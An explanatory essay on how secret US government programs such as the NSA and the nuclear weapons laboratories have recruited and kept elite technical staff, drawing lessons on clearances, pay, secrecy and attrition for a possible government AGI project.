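# Recruiting and keeping elite technical staff in secret government programs: the NSA, the weapons laboratories, NASA and the case of AI

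## What does secret government work ask of a researcher?

Several US government programs have depended on small numbers of exceptional technical staff. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, needs mathematicians. The nuclear weapons laboratories need physicists, and in the 1960s NASA needed engineers who could get a crew to the Moon. All of them competed with universities and private firms for these people. The NSA and the laboratories also required secrecy, while NASA worked largely in public, so NASA's history can help show how pay and mission affect recruitment, but not how secrecy does. A secret US government project to build advanced AI might also struggle to hire the people it needs, since most of them work at a few private companies that pay very well.

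### The proposals

The idea became prominent in 2024. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. *The Project* forecasts that the government would take charge of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at every mental task. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location by "late 26/27/28". Much of the argument depends on the risk of theft. Aschenbrenner thought that a private company probably could not stop Chinese intelligence from copying a finished model, and that only the US intelligence agencies could help it do so. The researchers would have to accept "extreme vetting", constant monitoring, work in a sealed facility and "reduced freedom to leave".

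That last phrase could refer to the site, the country or the job. Civilian employees in the United States can ordinarily resign, even from the most secret posts, so a ban on quitting would go well beyond what the NSA or the weapons laboratories ask.

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* with the approval of all 12 members. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating, the top priority in the system that lets defense orders be filled before other orders at suppliers. The recommendation covers money and equipment but leaves open who would staff the program and, beyond what the comparison with the atomic bomb implies, how secret it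 would be.

Some people who want a national effort want it to be open. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) proposed a public, civilian program modeled on Apollo. (Martell had been the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer.) They cited public trust and the spread of AI through the economy as reasons, not recruitment, but an open program would also spare its staff most of the conditions described below.

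As of early December 2026, no US government project to build AGI is publicly known. The nearest public program is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). Its first-year cohort had 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October 2026 is a task force that will consult companies, consumer groups and religious organizations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), though its name suggests something closer to an AGI project. People still compare AI development to the building of the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticized the comparison at length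 and recalled that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

A secret project might exist without anyone outside knowing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing about fission, and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. AI companies already keep many of their methods to themselves, so a similar silence would be weaker evidence today. Outsiders would be more likely to notice if several hundred well-known researchers left their jobs at about the same time.

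### The conditions of the work

A security clearance is an official finding that a person may receive classified information. The applicant fills in a long form about past addresses, jobs, debts, drug use and relatives or friends abroad. Background investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant, and then an official decides. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, which matters in a field where many researchers come from other countries. The NSA also requires a polygraph test, though many jobs at the weapons laboratories do not. After a person is cleared, automated systems keep searching records for signs of trouble.

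For the high-risk group that includes Top Secret, the background investigation alone averaged 82 days in April to June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government. The full process, from the first form to the recorded decision, averaged 148 days in January to March, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. That was down from 220 days the previous summer. The target is 75 days.

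Employees of private contractors have waited longer. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports that their Top Secret clearances took 227 days in the last three months of 2025, again excluding the slowest tenth. The figure comes from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most background investigations and gives separate contractor figures to an industry committee. When the agency later began to count every case, ClearanceJobs reported an average of 243 days, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision.

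Five to eight months is therefore a fair guess for someone who starts with no clearance, though the statistics are shaky. *DCSA Processing Times*, a post on a job board's blog, cites an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, which found 36 of the 42 timeliness figures it sampled to be inaccurate. The GAO separately found that initial Top Secret clearances took longer and longer between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, so the improvement in 2026 is recent.

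Agencies can let people start sooner by making a preliminary decision on partial checks. These decisions took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts in spring 2026. About 80 percent of people in vetting, at all levels, begin work before the final decision, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies had supplied data. Starting early does not necessarily give them access to secrets. A new hire at an ordinary agency can do unclassified tasks for a few months, but a project that is entirely secret may have few such tasks. A president who badly wanted such a project could presumably have a few hundred files processed first.

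Under compartmentalisation, people with a clearance learn only the secrets that their own task requires. Someone with a Top Secret clearance may have no right to know what the team across the corridor is doing, and may commit an offense by telling that team about their own work. This limits the damage that one spy can do, but it also hinders the casual talk through which researchers find one another's mistakes. The loss could be serious in AI, where one training run can depend on data, chips and algorithms together.

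The most sensitive work happens in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building with controlled entry and protection against eavesdropping. Researchers leave their phones outside and use computers that run on separate networks. They cannot do classified work from home.

Secret work probably differs most from a university career in its limits on publication. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign an agreement to submit later writing on related subjects to the government before anyone else sees it, and the duty lasts after they leave. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had to hand over the profits from a book about the fall of Saigon because he had published it without submitting it, even though the government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. In everyday work, a scientist's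 good result may appear late, with details removed, or only in a classified journal that no future employer can read.

Secret work also affects private life and later jobs. Cleared staff must report foreign travel and close or continuing contact with foreign citizens, which for an AI researcher could include old classmates and co-authors. Former officials may not represent a new employer before the government on particular matters they handled, and Congress has barred people who held certain intelligence posts from working for foreign governments, in some cases permanently. Neither rule stops anyone from joining an American AI company, but they face a harder problem there because they may not use or even mention much of what they learned.

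### Three possible employers

These duties depend on what secret information a person can see, regardless of who employs them. An engineer at a defense company who sees the same secrets as an NSA mathematician signs much the same papers. The employers differ in pay and job security.

Government agencies that hire researchers directly are limited in what they can pay. Most white-collar federal staff are paid on the General Schedule, where the highest salary in 2026 is $197,200, including the supplement for expensive cities, according to the Office of Personnel Management's pay tables. Bonuses can add to this, but for most staff a year's total may not exceed $253,100, and any surplus is held until the next year. Congress lets agency heads fill and pay "excepted" positions outside the normal civil service rules, within limits it sets, and NASA made heavy use of these positions in the 1960s.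 The NSA has its own pay system, though its grades track the General Schedule.

Government agencies cannot offer researchers shares, and shares that researchers already own can cause problems. Criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, so a researcher with a large stake in an AI company might have to sell it or stay away from the work they came to do.

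In exchange, the NSA has traditionally offered a safe job. In most of the civil service, a manager who wants to dismiss someone past probation must show cause, and the employee can appeal to an outside board. Most NSA staff lack that appeal. Civil service protection also doesn't rule out mass cuts. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) shrank in 2025 and then began rebuilding, and in September 2026 it had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). A researcher weighing a government offer could reasonably count both the missing appeal and the risk of cuts against it.

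A laboratory contractor is a university, company or consortium that runs a government-owned laboratory and employs its staff, who are therefore not civil servants. The weapons laboratories have worked this way since the Manhattan Project. The contractor, supervised by the Energy Department, sets salaries outside the General Schedule, but federal law limits how much of any one person's pay the government will reimburse. By 2024 that limit was above $600,000 a year, far more than an ordinary laboratory scientist earns, and the law allows exceptions for scientists and engineers with scarce skills. Staff do not have civil service tenure, and their jobs depend on the laboratory's budget, but they usually keep their jobs when a new contractor takes over.

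The researchers could also stay at a private company with a classified contract. They would keep their salaries and shares, and the company would sponsor their clearances, since nobody can apply for one alone. Their job security would depend on the company, and they would also have no work to do if they lost their clearance or their contract ended. The leading AI companies already do business with the military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records of contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which The Intercept sued to obtain.

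Both 2024 proposals lean towards company contracts. The Commission asked for contracting authority, and Aschenbrenner expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture, though he allowed that the military might employ the researchers directly. The government could also use compulsion if it needed to move quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, pointed to the Defense Production Act, which may let the president force companies to accept defense contracts, though lawyers dispute how far it reaches. Such an order would bind the company, but its researchers could still resign. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, urged outright nationalization in October, but that would not determine how the staff are paid. Congress could put them on the General Schedule or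 let a government-owned company set its own salaries.

### Counting who leaves and who never comes

Two measures are common in arguments about whether an employer can hire and keep the staff it needs. The attrition rate is the number of employees who leave in a year divided by the number employed at its start. Some published rates include retirements and dismissals while others include only resignations, so they may not be comparable. The offer acceptance rate is the share of job offers that outside candidates accept.

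A low overall attrition rate can hide heavy losses among the most important researchers. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 40 of whom do the work that everyone else builds on. In one year 50 people leave, including 20 of those 40. Attrition is 5 percent for the whole laboratory, a rate most employers would welcome, but 50 percent among the 40. There is reason to expect this pattern, because the best people tend to get the best outside offers and a government pay ceiling limits their pay the most. The NSA's public figures are averages over broad groups of staff, so they cannot rule it out.

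The acceptance rate has a different flaw, which is that it leaves out people who never apply. Suppose a project would gladly hire any of 500 researchers. Sixty of them apply, the project makes 30 offers, and 27 accept. Its acceptance rate is 90 percent, but it has hired only about one in twenty of the people it wanted. Vetting distorts the rate further. If an agency makes firm offers only after clearance, the rate looks better than it should because candidates unwilling to wait have already dropped out. If it counts offers made before the investigation, the rate includes some people who accept but never start work.

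Interviews with serving staff have the same weakness. People who have spent 20 years at the NSA can explain why they found the work worth the secrecy, but they are the ones who could tolerate it. Staff surveys and exit interviews miss anyone who read the clearance form and decided not to apply. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledged that many otherwise qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting. It did not estimate how many, and the number could not be worked out from personnel records.

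## Why did mathematicians join the NSA, and why did technical staff leave after 2015?

Mathematicians have joined the NSA mainly for the work. The problems are hard because foreign governments design their best ciphers to resist attack, and no university has the intercepted messages that a codebreaker needs. *Breach of Trust* (Bohannon, 2015) quotes an academic mathematician who recalled that recruiters promised "incredibly hard and interesting puzzles all day". The mathematician also felt a moral duty to help after the September 11 attacks, and had set aside university research several times to work for the agency.

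Short stints of this kind are an old practice. *The Evolving Relationship between Mathematics and Cryptology*, a set of historical slides, lists John von Neumann, A. A. Albert and Andrew Gleason among the mathematicians of a "trial year" in 1952 and mentions a summer symposium lasting several months. The NSA later paid for professors' sabbaticals and students' summer internships. A professor who works at the agency for one summer can still spend the rest of the year on publishable research, which makes secrecy much less of a drawback. The internships also gave the agency early contact with students, and its head of human resources told Congress in 2002 that this improved the chance of hiring them.

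The NSA also offered steady jobs when universities had few, as in the early 1970s and the early 1990s, though nobody knows how many people joined for that reason. The often-repeated claim that it is the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States comes from the agency itself, which publishes no headcount. The best outside figure comes from Samuel Rankin of the American Mathematical Society, who estimated that it hired 30 to 40 mathematicians a year (*Mathematicians and Computer Scientists Shrug over the NSA Hacking*, a 2013 article from Nature in Scientific American). At that rate, the NSA would have about 1,000 mathematicians if all of them stayed for 30 years.

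People who had accepted secret work would not necessarily move to a remote site for it. In 1951 the Joint Chiefs of Staff planned to move most of the NSA's predecessor, the Armed Forces Security Agency, from Washington to Fort Knox, Kentucky, partly to protect it from a Soviet atomic bomb. Housing there was scarce, and Kentucky was rigidly segregated. In a survey, most of the civilian staff said they planned to resign rather than go, according to *COLD WAR I*, a volume of the NSA's declassified official history, and the Joint Chiefs canceled the move that December.

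The agency moved instead to Fort Meade, Maryland, 22 miles from the Washington Monument. It paid for household moves and ran a Saturday bus so staff could look over the area. The personnel office had feared losing up to 30 percent of the civilians, but attrition was less than two percentage points above normal. Aschenbrenner's plan to move AI researchers to a secure site might depend just as heavily on where the site is.

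### An institute at Princeton and a new personnel law

In 1957 President Eisenhower asked a panel under William O. Baker, vice president for research at Bell Laboratories, whether the NSA had a realistic chance of reading the Soviet Union's best ciphers. Baker reported in February 1958 that no national strategy should depend on doing so. The panel also thought the attempt had occupied too many of the agency's most able people, and it wanted them spread across ciphers that the NSA had some chance of breaking.

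Baker proposed a separate institute for pure research in codebreaking, modeled on Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The NSA has to produce intelligence every day, so its managers are tempted to put their best mathematicians on that day's work. Researchers at an institute elsewhere would be harder to reassign.

The CIA thought the institute unnecessary. Edward Lansdale, a Defense Department official, objected that codebreakers often got into a country's best systems by first working on its middling ones, so separating the people who worked on each would deprive both groups of useful knowledge. Critics also expected severe morale problems at the NSA if part of its mission went to an institute under better-paid private consultants.

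The resulting organization was much smaller than Los Alamos. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a government-funded research organization that a group of universities had formed in 1956, set up a Communications Research Division in a building on Princeton's campus. The logician Barkley Rosser ran it, with Richard Leibler, formerly the NSA's head of mathematics research, as deputy. Most of its staff were academic mathematicians. Only six came from the NSA, so the division took few of the agency's own codebreakers, which partly met Lansdale's objection.

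The Institute for Defense Analyses, which broke codes for the NSA, offered terms that suited academics. James Simons, who later founded the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, worked there in the 1960s and recalled that staff could spend up to half their time on their own mathematics. This freedom did not extend to politics, and Simons lost the job in 1968 after publicly opposing the Vietnam War.

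A presidential memorandum, not a statute, had created the NSA, so the agency had no legal basis for a separate personnel system and had to apply civil service rules written for open workplaces. In 1959, Congress passed Public Law 86-36, which exempted the NSA from the laws on classifying and grading civilian jobs, a freedom the CIA had had from the start. The law also let the NSA withhold the number of its employees and their names, titles and duties, so nobody outside the agency can check the claim about mathematicians.

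The exemption did not guarantee promotion on merit. More than half a century later, former employees complained that the agency's promotion system favored seniority over skill.

### The reaction to Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which showed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Many mathematicians were more disturbed by a disclosure that September about Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had approved in 2006. Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess.

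The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number that changes at every step. Multiplying Q by the secret number gives the output, and multiplying P by it gives the next secret number. Anyone who knows a number d for which P equals d times Q can multiply an output by d to get the next secret number, then predict everything that follows. In practice this takes a little guesswork, because the generator discards a few digits. Working out d from the points is infeasible, but whoever chose the points could have picked d first and used it to generate them.

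Microsoft researchers had pointed out the possible flaw in 2007. According to Snowden's documents, the NSA was the algorithm's sole author and had worked behind the scenes to get it adopted. NIST withdrew its support in April 2014.

In an open letter that the AMS published in February 2014, Thomas Hales of the University of Pittsburgh argued that a design with this structure was "no accident". Alexander Beilinson of the University of Chicago wanted the AMS to cut all ties with the NSA. Tom Leinster of the University of Edinburgh urged mathematicians to consider refusing to work for the NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ. David Vogan, the AMS's president, compared the back door to falsifying medical research for profit.

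Richard George, who had worked at the NSA for 41 years, replied that colleagues there "would not dream of violating U.S. citizens' rights". He dismissed the charge of weakened algorithms as innuendo, saying he had never heard of a proven weakness linked to the agency. His defense was strongest on intent, because nobody outside the NSA had proved that it kept the secret number d, but the weakness itself was by then well established.

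The AMS took no action. Vogan described a meeting with one of its governing committees as "terrible" and thought that ordinary members cared little more than the society's leaders did. NSA money might explain a little of this indifference. The society ran peer review for an NSA program that was to spend $4 million in 2015 on grants, internships, sabbaticals and conferences, but other federal agencies gave mathematicians more than $400 million a year. Researchers in a few fields, such as number theory, did depend on NSA money. The researchers who felt most uneasy tended to work on computer security and cryptography and had relied on the standards in question.

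There are no public figures on applications to the NSA from before and after the 2013 leaks, so it is unclear whether recruiting suffered. The agency needed 1,600 recruits in 2015, hundreds of them in fields like computer science and mathematics, and said it was finding them, according to an NPR story carried by GBH (2015). Even if it filled every post, the applicants may have been weaker than before, because an agency can hire its second choices. Daniel Swann, a security student at Johns Hopkins University, had once expected to work for the NSA but now ruled it out, partly on moral grounds. Neal Ziring, who helped lead the agency's work with universities, had met some students with doubts and others who were more eager to join because of the leaks.

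Ziring considered pay a much bigger problem. At one career fair the NSA's table stood opposite Facebook's, and Microsoft had paid Swann $7,000 a month as an intern. The pool of candidates was also small, because the NSA can hire only US citizens. The Johns Hopkins institute where Swann studied expected to award 31 master's degrees that year, five of them to US citizens.

### Departures after 2015

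Reuters reported in March 2017 that the NSA had lost 3.3 percent of its staff in 2015 and that the rate had since reached a "little less than 6 percent". An agency spokesman said the rate had risen steadily since 2009. A steady rise would not nearly double the rate in little more than a year, so either departures had sped up or the two figures measured different things.

The Washington Post reported on the NSA's technical staff in January 2018, in a story that The Virginia Gazette reprinted as *NSA is losing talent over low pay, flagging morale and reorganization*. Agency officials put attrition at 5.6 percent among specialists in science, technology and mathematics. Attrition was 8 or 9 percent among hackers and the people who watch for cyberattacks around the clock.

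The effect of these small annual departure rates compounds. If a share r of a group leaves each year, the fraction remaining after n years is (1 − r)ⁿ, and half have left after ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − r) years. The table applies these formulas to people hired in the same year.

| Staff | Yearly attrition | Years until half have left | Share left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency, 2015 | 3.3% | 21 | 71% |
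| Whole agency, early 2017 | just under 6% | 11 | 54% |
| Science, technology and mathematics, January 2018 | 5.6% | 12 | 56% |
| Hackers and cyberattack watch staff, January 2018 | 8–9% | 7–8 | 39–43% |

The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave in any year, but departures were clustered. A former employee told the Post that people "tend to quit in packs", and a former official said some groups had lost almost half of their staff. Both accounts are compatible with an average of 5.6 percent.

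Pay is an obvious reason for technical staff to leave. Industry had paid better than the NSA for decades, but its demand for these workers grew as the economy recovered from the recession and companies began to take security more seriously. Private cybersecurity jobs could pay $200,000 or more, so fairly junior people in industry could earn more than the NSA's top officials. Sources told Reuters that a tight budget had left the agency too little money for promotions and that some younger employees needed second jobs to live near Washington. Growing demand from industry fits a slow rise in departures from 2009 better than a jump after 2015.

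The reorganization may help explain the jump in departures. In 2016 Admiral Michael Rogers, the director, launched a plan called NSA21 to merge the agency's electronic spying with its defense of networks. The plan also put business management and human resources on a par with research and engineering, and it left some career staff unsure what their jobs now were. A former employee quoted in *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* (Matishak, 2026) complained that NSA21 had separated the people who write hacking tools from the people who use them, just as the two groups were moving closer together. Rogers may have made matters worse at a 2016 meeting of the hacking division. When someone raised the departures, he denied that attrition had risen and told the staff to stop complaining and get back to work.

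Snowden's leaks hurt morale and public trust. Later breaches, including the theft of the agency's own hacking tools, led to tighter limits on access to data and a hunt for leakers inside the agency, and current and former employees described an atmosphere of suspicion. In 2017 Rogers warned that security measures which drove away the best people would be "a self-induced mission kill". Recruits cannot foresee this drawback of secrecy, because the rules may tighten after they join.

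Retirement also explains some of the losses, because the NSA had hired heavily in the 1980s. It probably matters less for the hackers in Tailored Access Operations (TAO). The unit's pace of work has always given it higher turnover than the rest of the agency, so 8 or 9 percent may not have been far from normal there. President Trump's attacks on the intelligence agencies came too late to explain most of the rise, because he had been in office for less than six weeks when Reuters published its figures.

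The published attrition rates do not separate resignations from retirements, and nobody outside the NSA can say how much each cause contributed. Most plausibly, demand from other employers raised attrition gradually, while the reorganization and Rogers's handling of it persuaded many people to leave at once.

Some insiders were less worried. The NSA's attrition rates were low by technology industry standards, and the agency was filling its vacancies. George Barnes, the deputy director, pointed out that skilled people had always left, often for contractors that support the NSA's work, so the government kept some of their expertise. But a senior intelligence official told the Post that most of the newcomers lacked the experience of the people they replaced. Current and former TAO hackers say that a recruit there can need more than a year to qualify to work alone. If such a unit lost 9 percent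 of its staff a year and replaced each of them the same day, trainees would still hold about a tenth of its posts.

### The 2025 cuts and the return to hiring

The NSA's losses in 2025 differed from the earlier ones because the government wanted people to leave. The Trump administration was shrinking the federal workforce, and the agency met its goal of cutting about 2,000 people by December, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say*. The agency dismissed some of them, and others left voluntarily or accepted deferred resignation, under which they stopped work early but were still paid for a set period.

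*NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit* (Matishak, 2026) put the year's loss at about 2,100 people, or 8 percent of the workforce. That would make the workforce roughly 26,000, well below the 39,000 civilian and military staff that a 2024 document on a Maryland state website gives, so the percentage presumably covers only civilians. Comparing it with the earlier attrition rates would be misleading anyway, because it includes people the agency pushed out.

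A former official told Matishak that departures from TAO were in the "low dozens". The unit had more than 2,000 people before the NSA renamed it about ten years ago. At that size, ordinary turnover of 8 or 9 percent would mean at least 160 departures a year. Either the unit is now much smaller, or the official was counting only people who left because of the cuts.

Nextgov/FCW's *A leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten NSA morale, operational strength* reported in November 2025 that some of those who left the NSA had trouble finding work. Buyouts might be expected to remove the people with the best outside offers, but the job market was crowded, and skills built at Fort Meade did not match what companies wanted. The agency had gone seven months without a permanent director, after the White House fired General Timothy Haugh in April. It paused a program that hired new law graduates, and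 a former official thought that rebuilding it could take two to five years because younger students would hear of the rejections and not apply.

By the summer of 2026 the NSA was trying to rehire former staff. In July it restored the TAO name, undoing part of NSA21. It also invited hundreds of the unit's former members to an August reunion at Fort Meade, with a recruiting pitch from the deputy director, Tim Kosiba. Many alumni still held clearances through jobs with contractors, so they could return without months of vetting, and some might also need less time to requalify.

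General Joshua Rudd, who became director in March, then announced another reorganization, into five mission centers, one of them for AI. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the centers should be fully working by January 2027, and that current and former officials still regarded NSA21 as a failure. The new centers needed leaders, and a former official told the Washington Post, "They are begging people to come back, especially leaders" (quoted in Francis, 2026, *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*). Rudd also considered outsiders to lead them, which some staff disliked. The NSA had tried an outsider in 1957, when a CBS executive with no background in codebreaking became deputy director and quit within six months.

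Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA from 2018 to 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's board, called the new reorganization "probably necessary" in October. He also warned that agencies were competing with private companies for technical people while their own staff aged. According to figures he cited in Otto's *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'* (2026), 10 percent of employees across the government's national security workforce are under 30 and 13.5 percent could retire immediately.

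The NSA had begun a recruitment campaign by early November, according to Intelligence Online's *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026). The size of the NSA's workforce is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 2,100 people it has replaced.

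## How did the weapons laboratories and NASA compete with private pay?

Unlike the NSA, the nuclear weapons laboratories hire through contractors, and in the 1960s NASA left most of the work on Apollo to private companies. Both arrangements let the government pay scientists and engineers more than its own salary rules allowed. Neither arrangement matched the best private offers, so the laboratories and NASA also relied on the appeal of the work.

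### Recruiting for Los Alamos

Robert Oppenheimer began to staff Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, when most American physicists already had war work. He spent the first three months of 1943 crossing the country to find recruits, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history. The first plan was for about 100 scientists. Many recruits came in whole research groups and brought their equipment. A team from Wisconsin brought two particle accelerators, and one from Princeton learned to run Harvard's cyclotron, took it apart and shipped it west. Hawkins (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, the official account of the war years, judged that bringing this equipment let work begin much earlier.

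The pay was unremarkable. Under the "no loss no gain" rule, many scientists earned what they had earned before, with professors' ten-month salaries extended to cover twelve months, so scientists from industry earned more than those from universities. Others were paid on a government scale based on their degree and the years since they got it. The laboratory had to hire technicians at market rates, and some earned more than young physicists. The government did not approve a policy on raises until February 1944. Hawkins thought that scientists put up with the isolation because the work interested them and they knew it mattered. Technicians and office staff were harder to find.

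The draft also helped. The average scientific or technical employee was under 30, and the laboratory did all it could to get its staff deferred. From late 1943 the Army also assigned technically trained soldiers to Los Alamos, and about 1,600 were there by the end of the war. A peacetime project would have neither advantage.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, at first wanted the scientists to become Army officers. Oppenheimer accepted his reasons but worried that a chain of command was a poor way to make scientific decisions, according to OSTI's *Establishing Los Alamos*, an Energy Department history. Robert Bacher and I. I. Rabi, physicists at MIT's wartime radar laboratory, objected strongly. Groves and the government science adviser James Conant offered a compromise in the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943). The laboratory would start out civilian, no scientist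 would become an officer before 1944, and nobody would have to accept a commission even then. Oppenheimer could show the letter to recruits.

*"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* recounts that Bacher came to run experimental physics but submitted a resignation that would take effect if the laboratory became military. Rabi stayed at MIT and worked as a consultant. Groves never carried out the plan to make the laboratory military, because the problems he had expected with a civilian one did not appear.

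### Open discussion behind a fence

Many recruits had seen compartmentalisation, the Army's usual practice, on other war projects and were, in Hawkins's words, "vigorously opposed" to it. Nobody could decide in advance who needed to know what, because the bomb needed physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers to solve problems that nobody could yet list. Oppenheimer raised the same difficulty in *Oppenheimer's Invitation to Fermi*, a March 1943 letter to the physicist Enrico Fermi. He wrote that earlier work had been so compartmentalised that the new laboratory would gain from a long and thorough discussion before it settled its program.

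Scientists could talk freely inside the laboratory in return for accepting tighter limits on contact with anyone outside. Groves made Oppenheimer responsible for security policy so that Army officers would not control what scientists told each other. Everyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training could attend a weekly colloquium, and those who went regularly got a fairly complete picture of the effort. Speakers sometimes left out numbers or avoided subjects of more military than scientific interest. This openness was dangerous, since Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

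For about a year and a half, staff could not travel beyond the local area or meet outside friends except on laboratory business or in an emergency. The Army began to censor their mail in December 1943. Many of them had asked for official censorship because they suspected that someone was already opening their letters in secret.

Groves's strict barriers between Los Alamos and the project's other sites hampered the work. In the summer of 1943 the laboratory received such vague and contradictory estimates of when it would get uranium and plutonium that its governing board said it could not draw up a schedule. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the production plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until that November.

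The University of California held the contract to run the laboratory and employed its civilian staff, an arrangement that became the model for later laboratory contractors. During the war, the university had little part in managing the laboratory. Security rules kept its officers out of discussions of technical policy, and an Army officer in Los Angeles could veto salaries. The scientists, rather than the university, created the academic atmosphere.

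### Rebuilding after the war

Once Japan surrendered, the staff had much less reason to put up with life at Los Alamos. Universities were rebuilding their science departments and, like industry, offered higher salaries. *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official account of the period up to December 1946, lists eight leaders of the wartime technical divisions, all of whom had left by early February 1946. Most of the soldiers wanted only to go home, and a severe water shortage that winter probably drove more people to leave.

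Norris Bradbury, who replaced Oppenheimer in October 1945, expected the staff to shrink to about a third of its wartime size. Soldiers had lived in barracks, but the civilians who replaced them would want family houses, and there were too few. Some of the staff wanted to abandon the laboratory as a monument, and others wanted it to do only peaceful research. Bradbury decided it would keep designing weapons and also take on longer-term research.

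Wartime wage controls still applied, so the laboratory at first sought exemptions for individual scientists. In February 1946 it won approval for a new salary scale. Many scientists stayed even though they still had better offers elsewhere. Truslow and Smith attributed this to interesting work, belief that the country needed it, loyalty to the place where some had begun their careers, and the New Mexico landscape. Their explanation was an insiders' impression of colleagues who had stayed, not a survey finding.

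Soldiers who promised to stay at least six months could get a civilian job, and often an early discharge, and many accepted. The laboratory also paid for people's journeys home whenever they chose to leave, which made it easy to put off deciding whether to go. In May 1946 it announced that it would stop paying in September, and those who had been hesitating made up their minds.

Another scheme may have made it easier to leave. Senior scientists taught courses, jokingly called Los Alamos University, to help junior staff return to college. About 680 people enrolled, and the classes interfered with rebuilding the laboratory because they met during working hours.

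Bradbury kept many departing staff on as consultants. In July 1946, universities from west of the Mississippi sent representatives to discuss letting graduate students do their thesis research at Los Alamos. In August, 57 outsiders attended a six-day conference on the laboratory's work. Like the NSA's summer programs, these links let professors contribute without leaving their universities.

The atomic tests at Bikini in the Pacific that summer were less popular. Few scientists expected to learn much from them, and the laboratory had to offer extra pay to recruit for them. The tests occupied about 150 people, an eighth of the staff, for almost nine months. Truslow and Smith nevertheless thought the tests gave a drifting laboratory a goal.

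### The Cold War laboratories

Bradbury remained director of Los Alamos until 1970, according to the American Institute of Physics. The University of California ran Los Alamos throughout the Cold War, along with Livermore, a second weapons laboratory that opened in California in 1952. Physicists who joined either laboratory became university employees with a university pension, and they could publish their unclassified work. These terms made secret work less of a change for people considering leaving academic life.

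The laboratories also gave some scientists time for their own research. In 1951 Frederick Reines, who had spent years on bomb tests at Los Alamos, asked his division leader for time to think about fundamental physics. He and his colleague Clyde Cowan detected the neutrino five years later and published the result openly. The discovery won Reines a share of the 1995 Nobel Prize.

The laboratories had equipment that few universities could afford. After the war Los Alamos bought the cyclotron it had borrowed from Harvard and began to build an accelerator that was the largest of its type when it was designed. Both laboratories were regularly among the first customers for the fastest computers. In 1972 Los Alamos opened a half-mile proton accelerator, which outside physicists could also use.

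It is hard to say how much any of this helped recruitment, because secure funding and a belief in nuclear deterrence also attracted staff. Weapons designers had unusually few alternatives, too. They could use their general skills in physics or computing elsewhere, but no private company designs nuclear weapons for its own customers.

### The laboratories today

Consortia took over Los Alamos in 2006 and Livermore in 2007. The University of California still belongs to both groups, which answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) examined recruitment by six contractors at seven sites. The contractors employed about 55,000 people, roughly three-fifths at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories and the rest at production plants and the Nevada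 test site.

Six of the sites reached at least 93 percent of their planned staffing in every year examined between 2018 and 2022, and most were close to 100 percent in most years. The seventh tracks hiring instead and beat its hiring target in 2022. These results are good, but the staffing targets are easier to meet than they appear, because the contractors write their own staffing plans and can revise them during the year to fit the available money.

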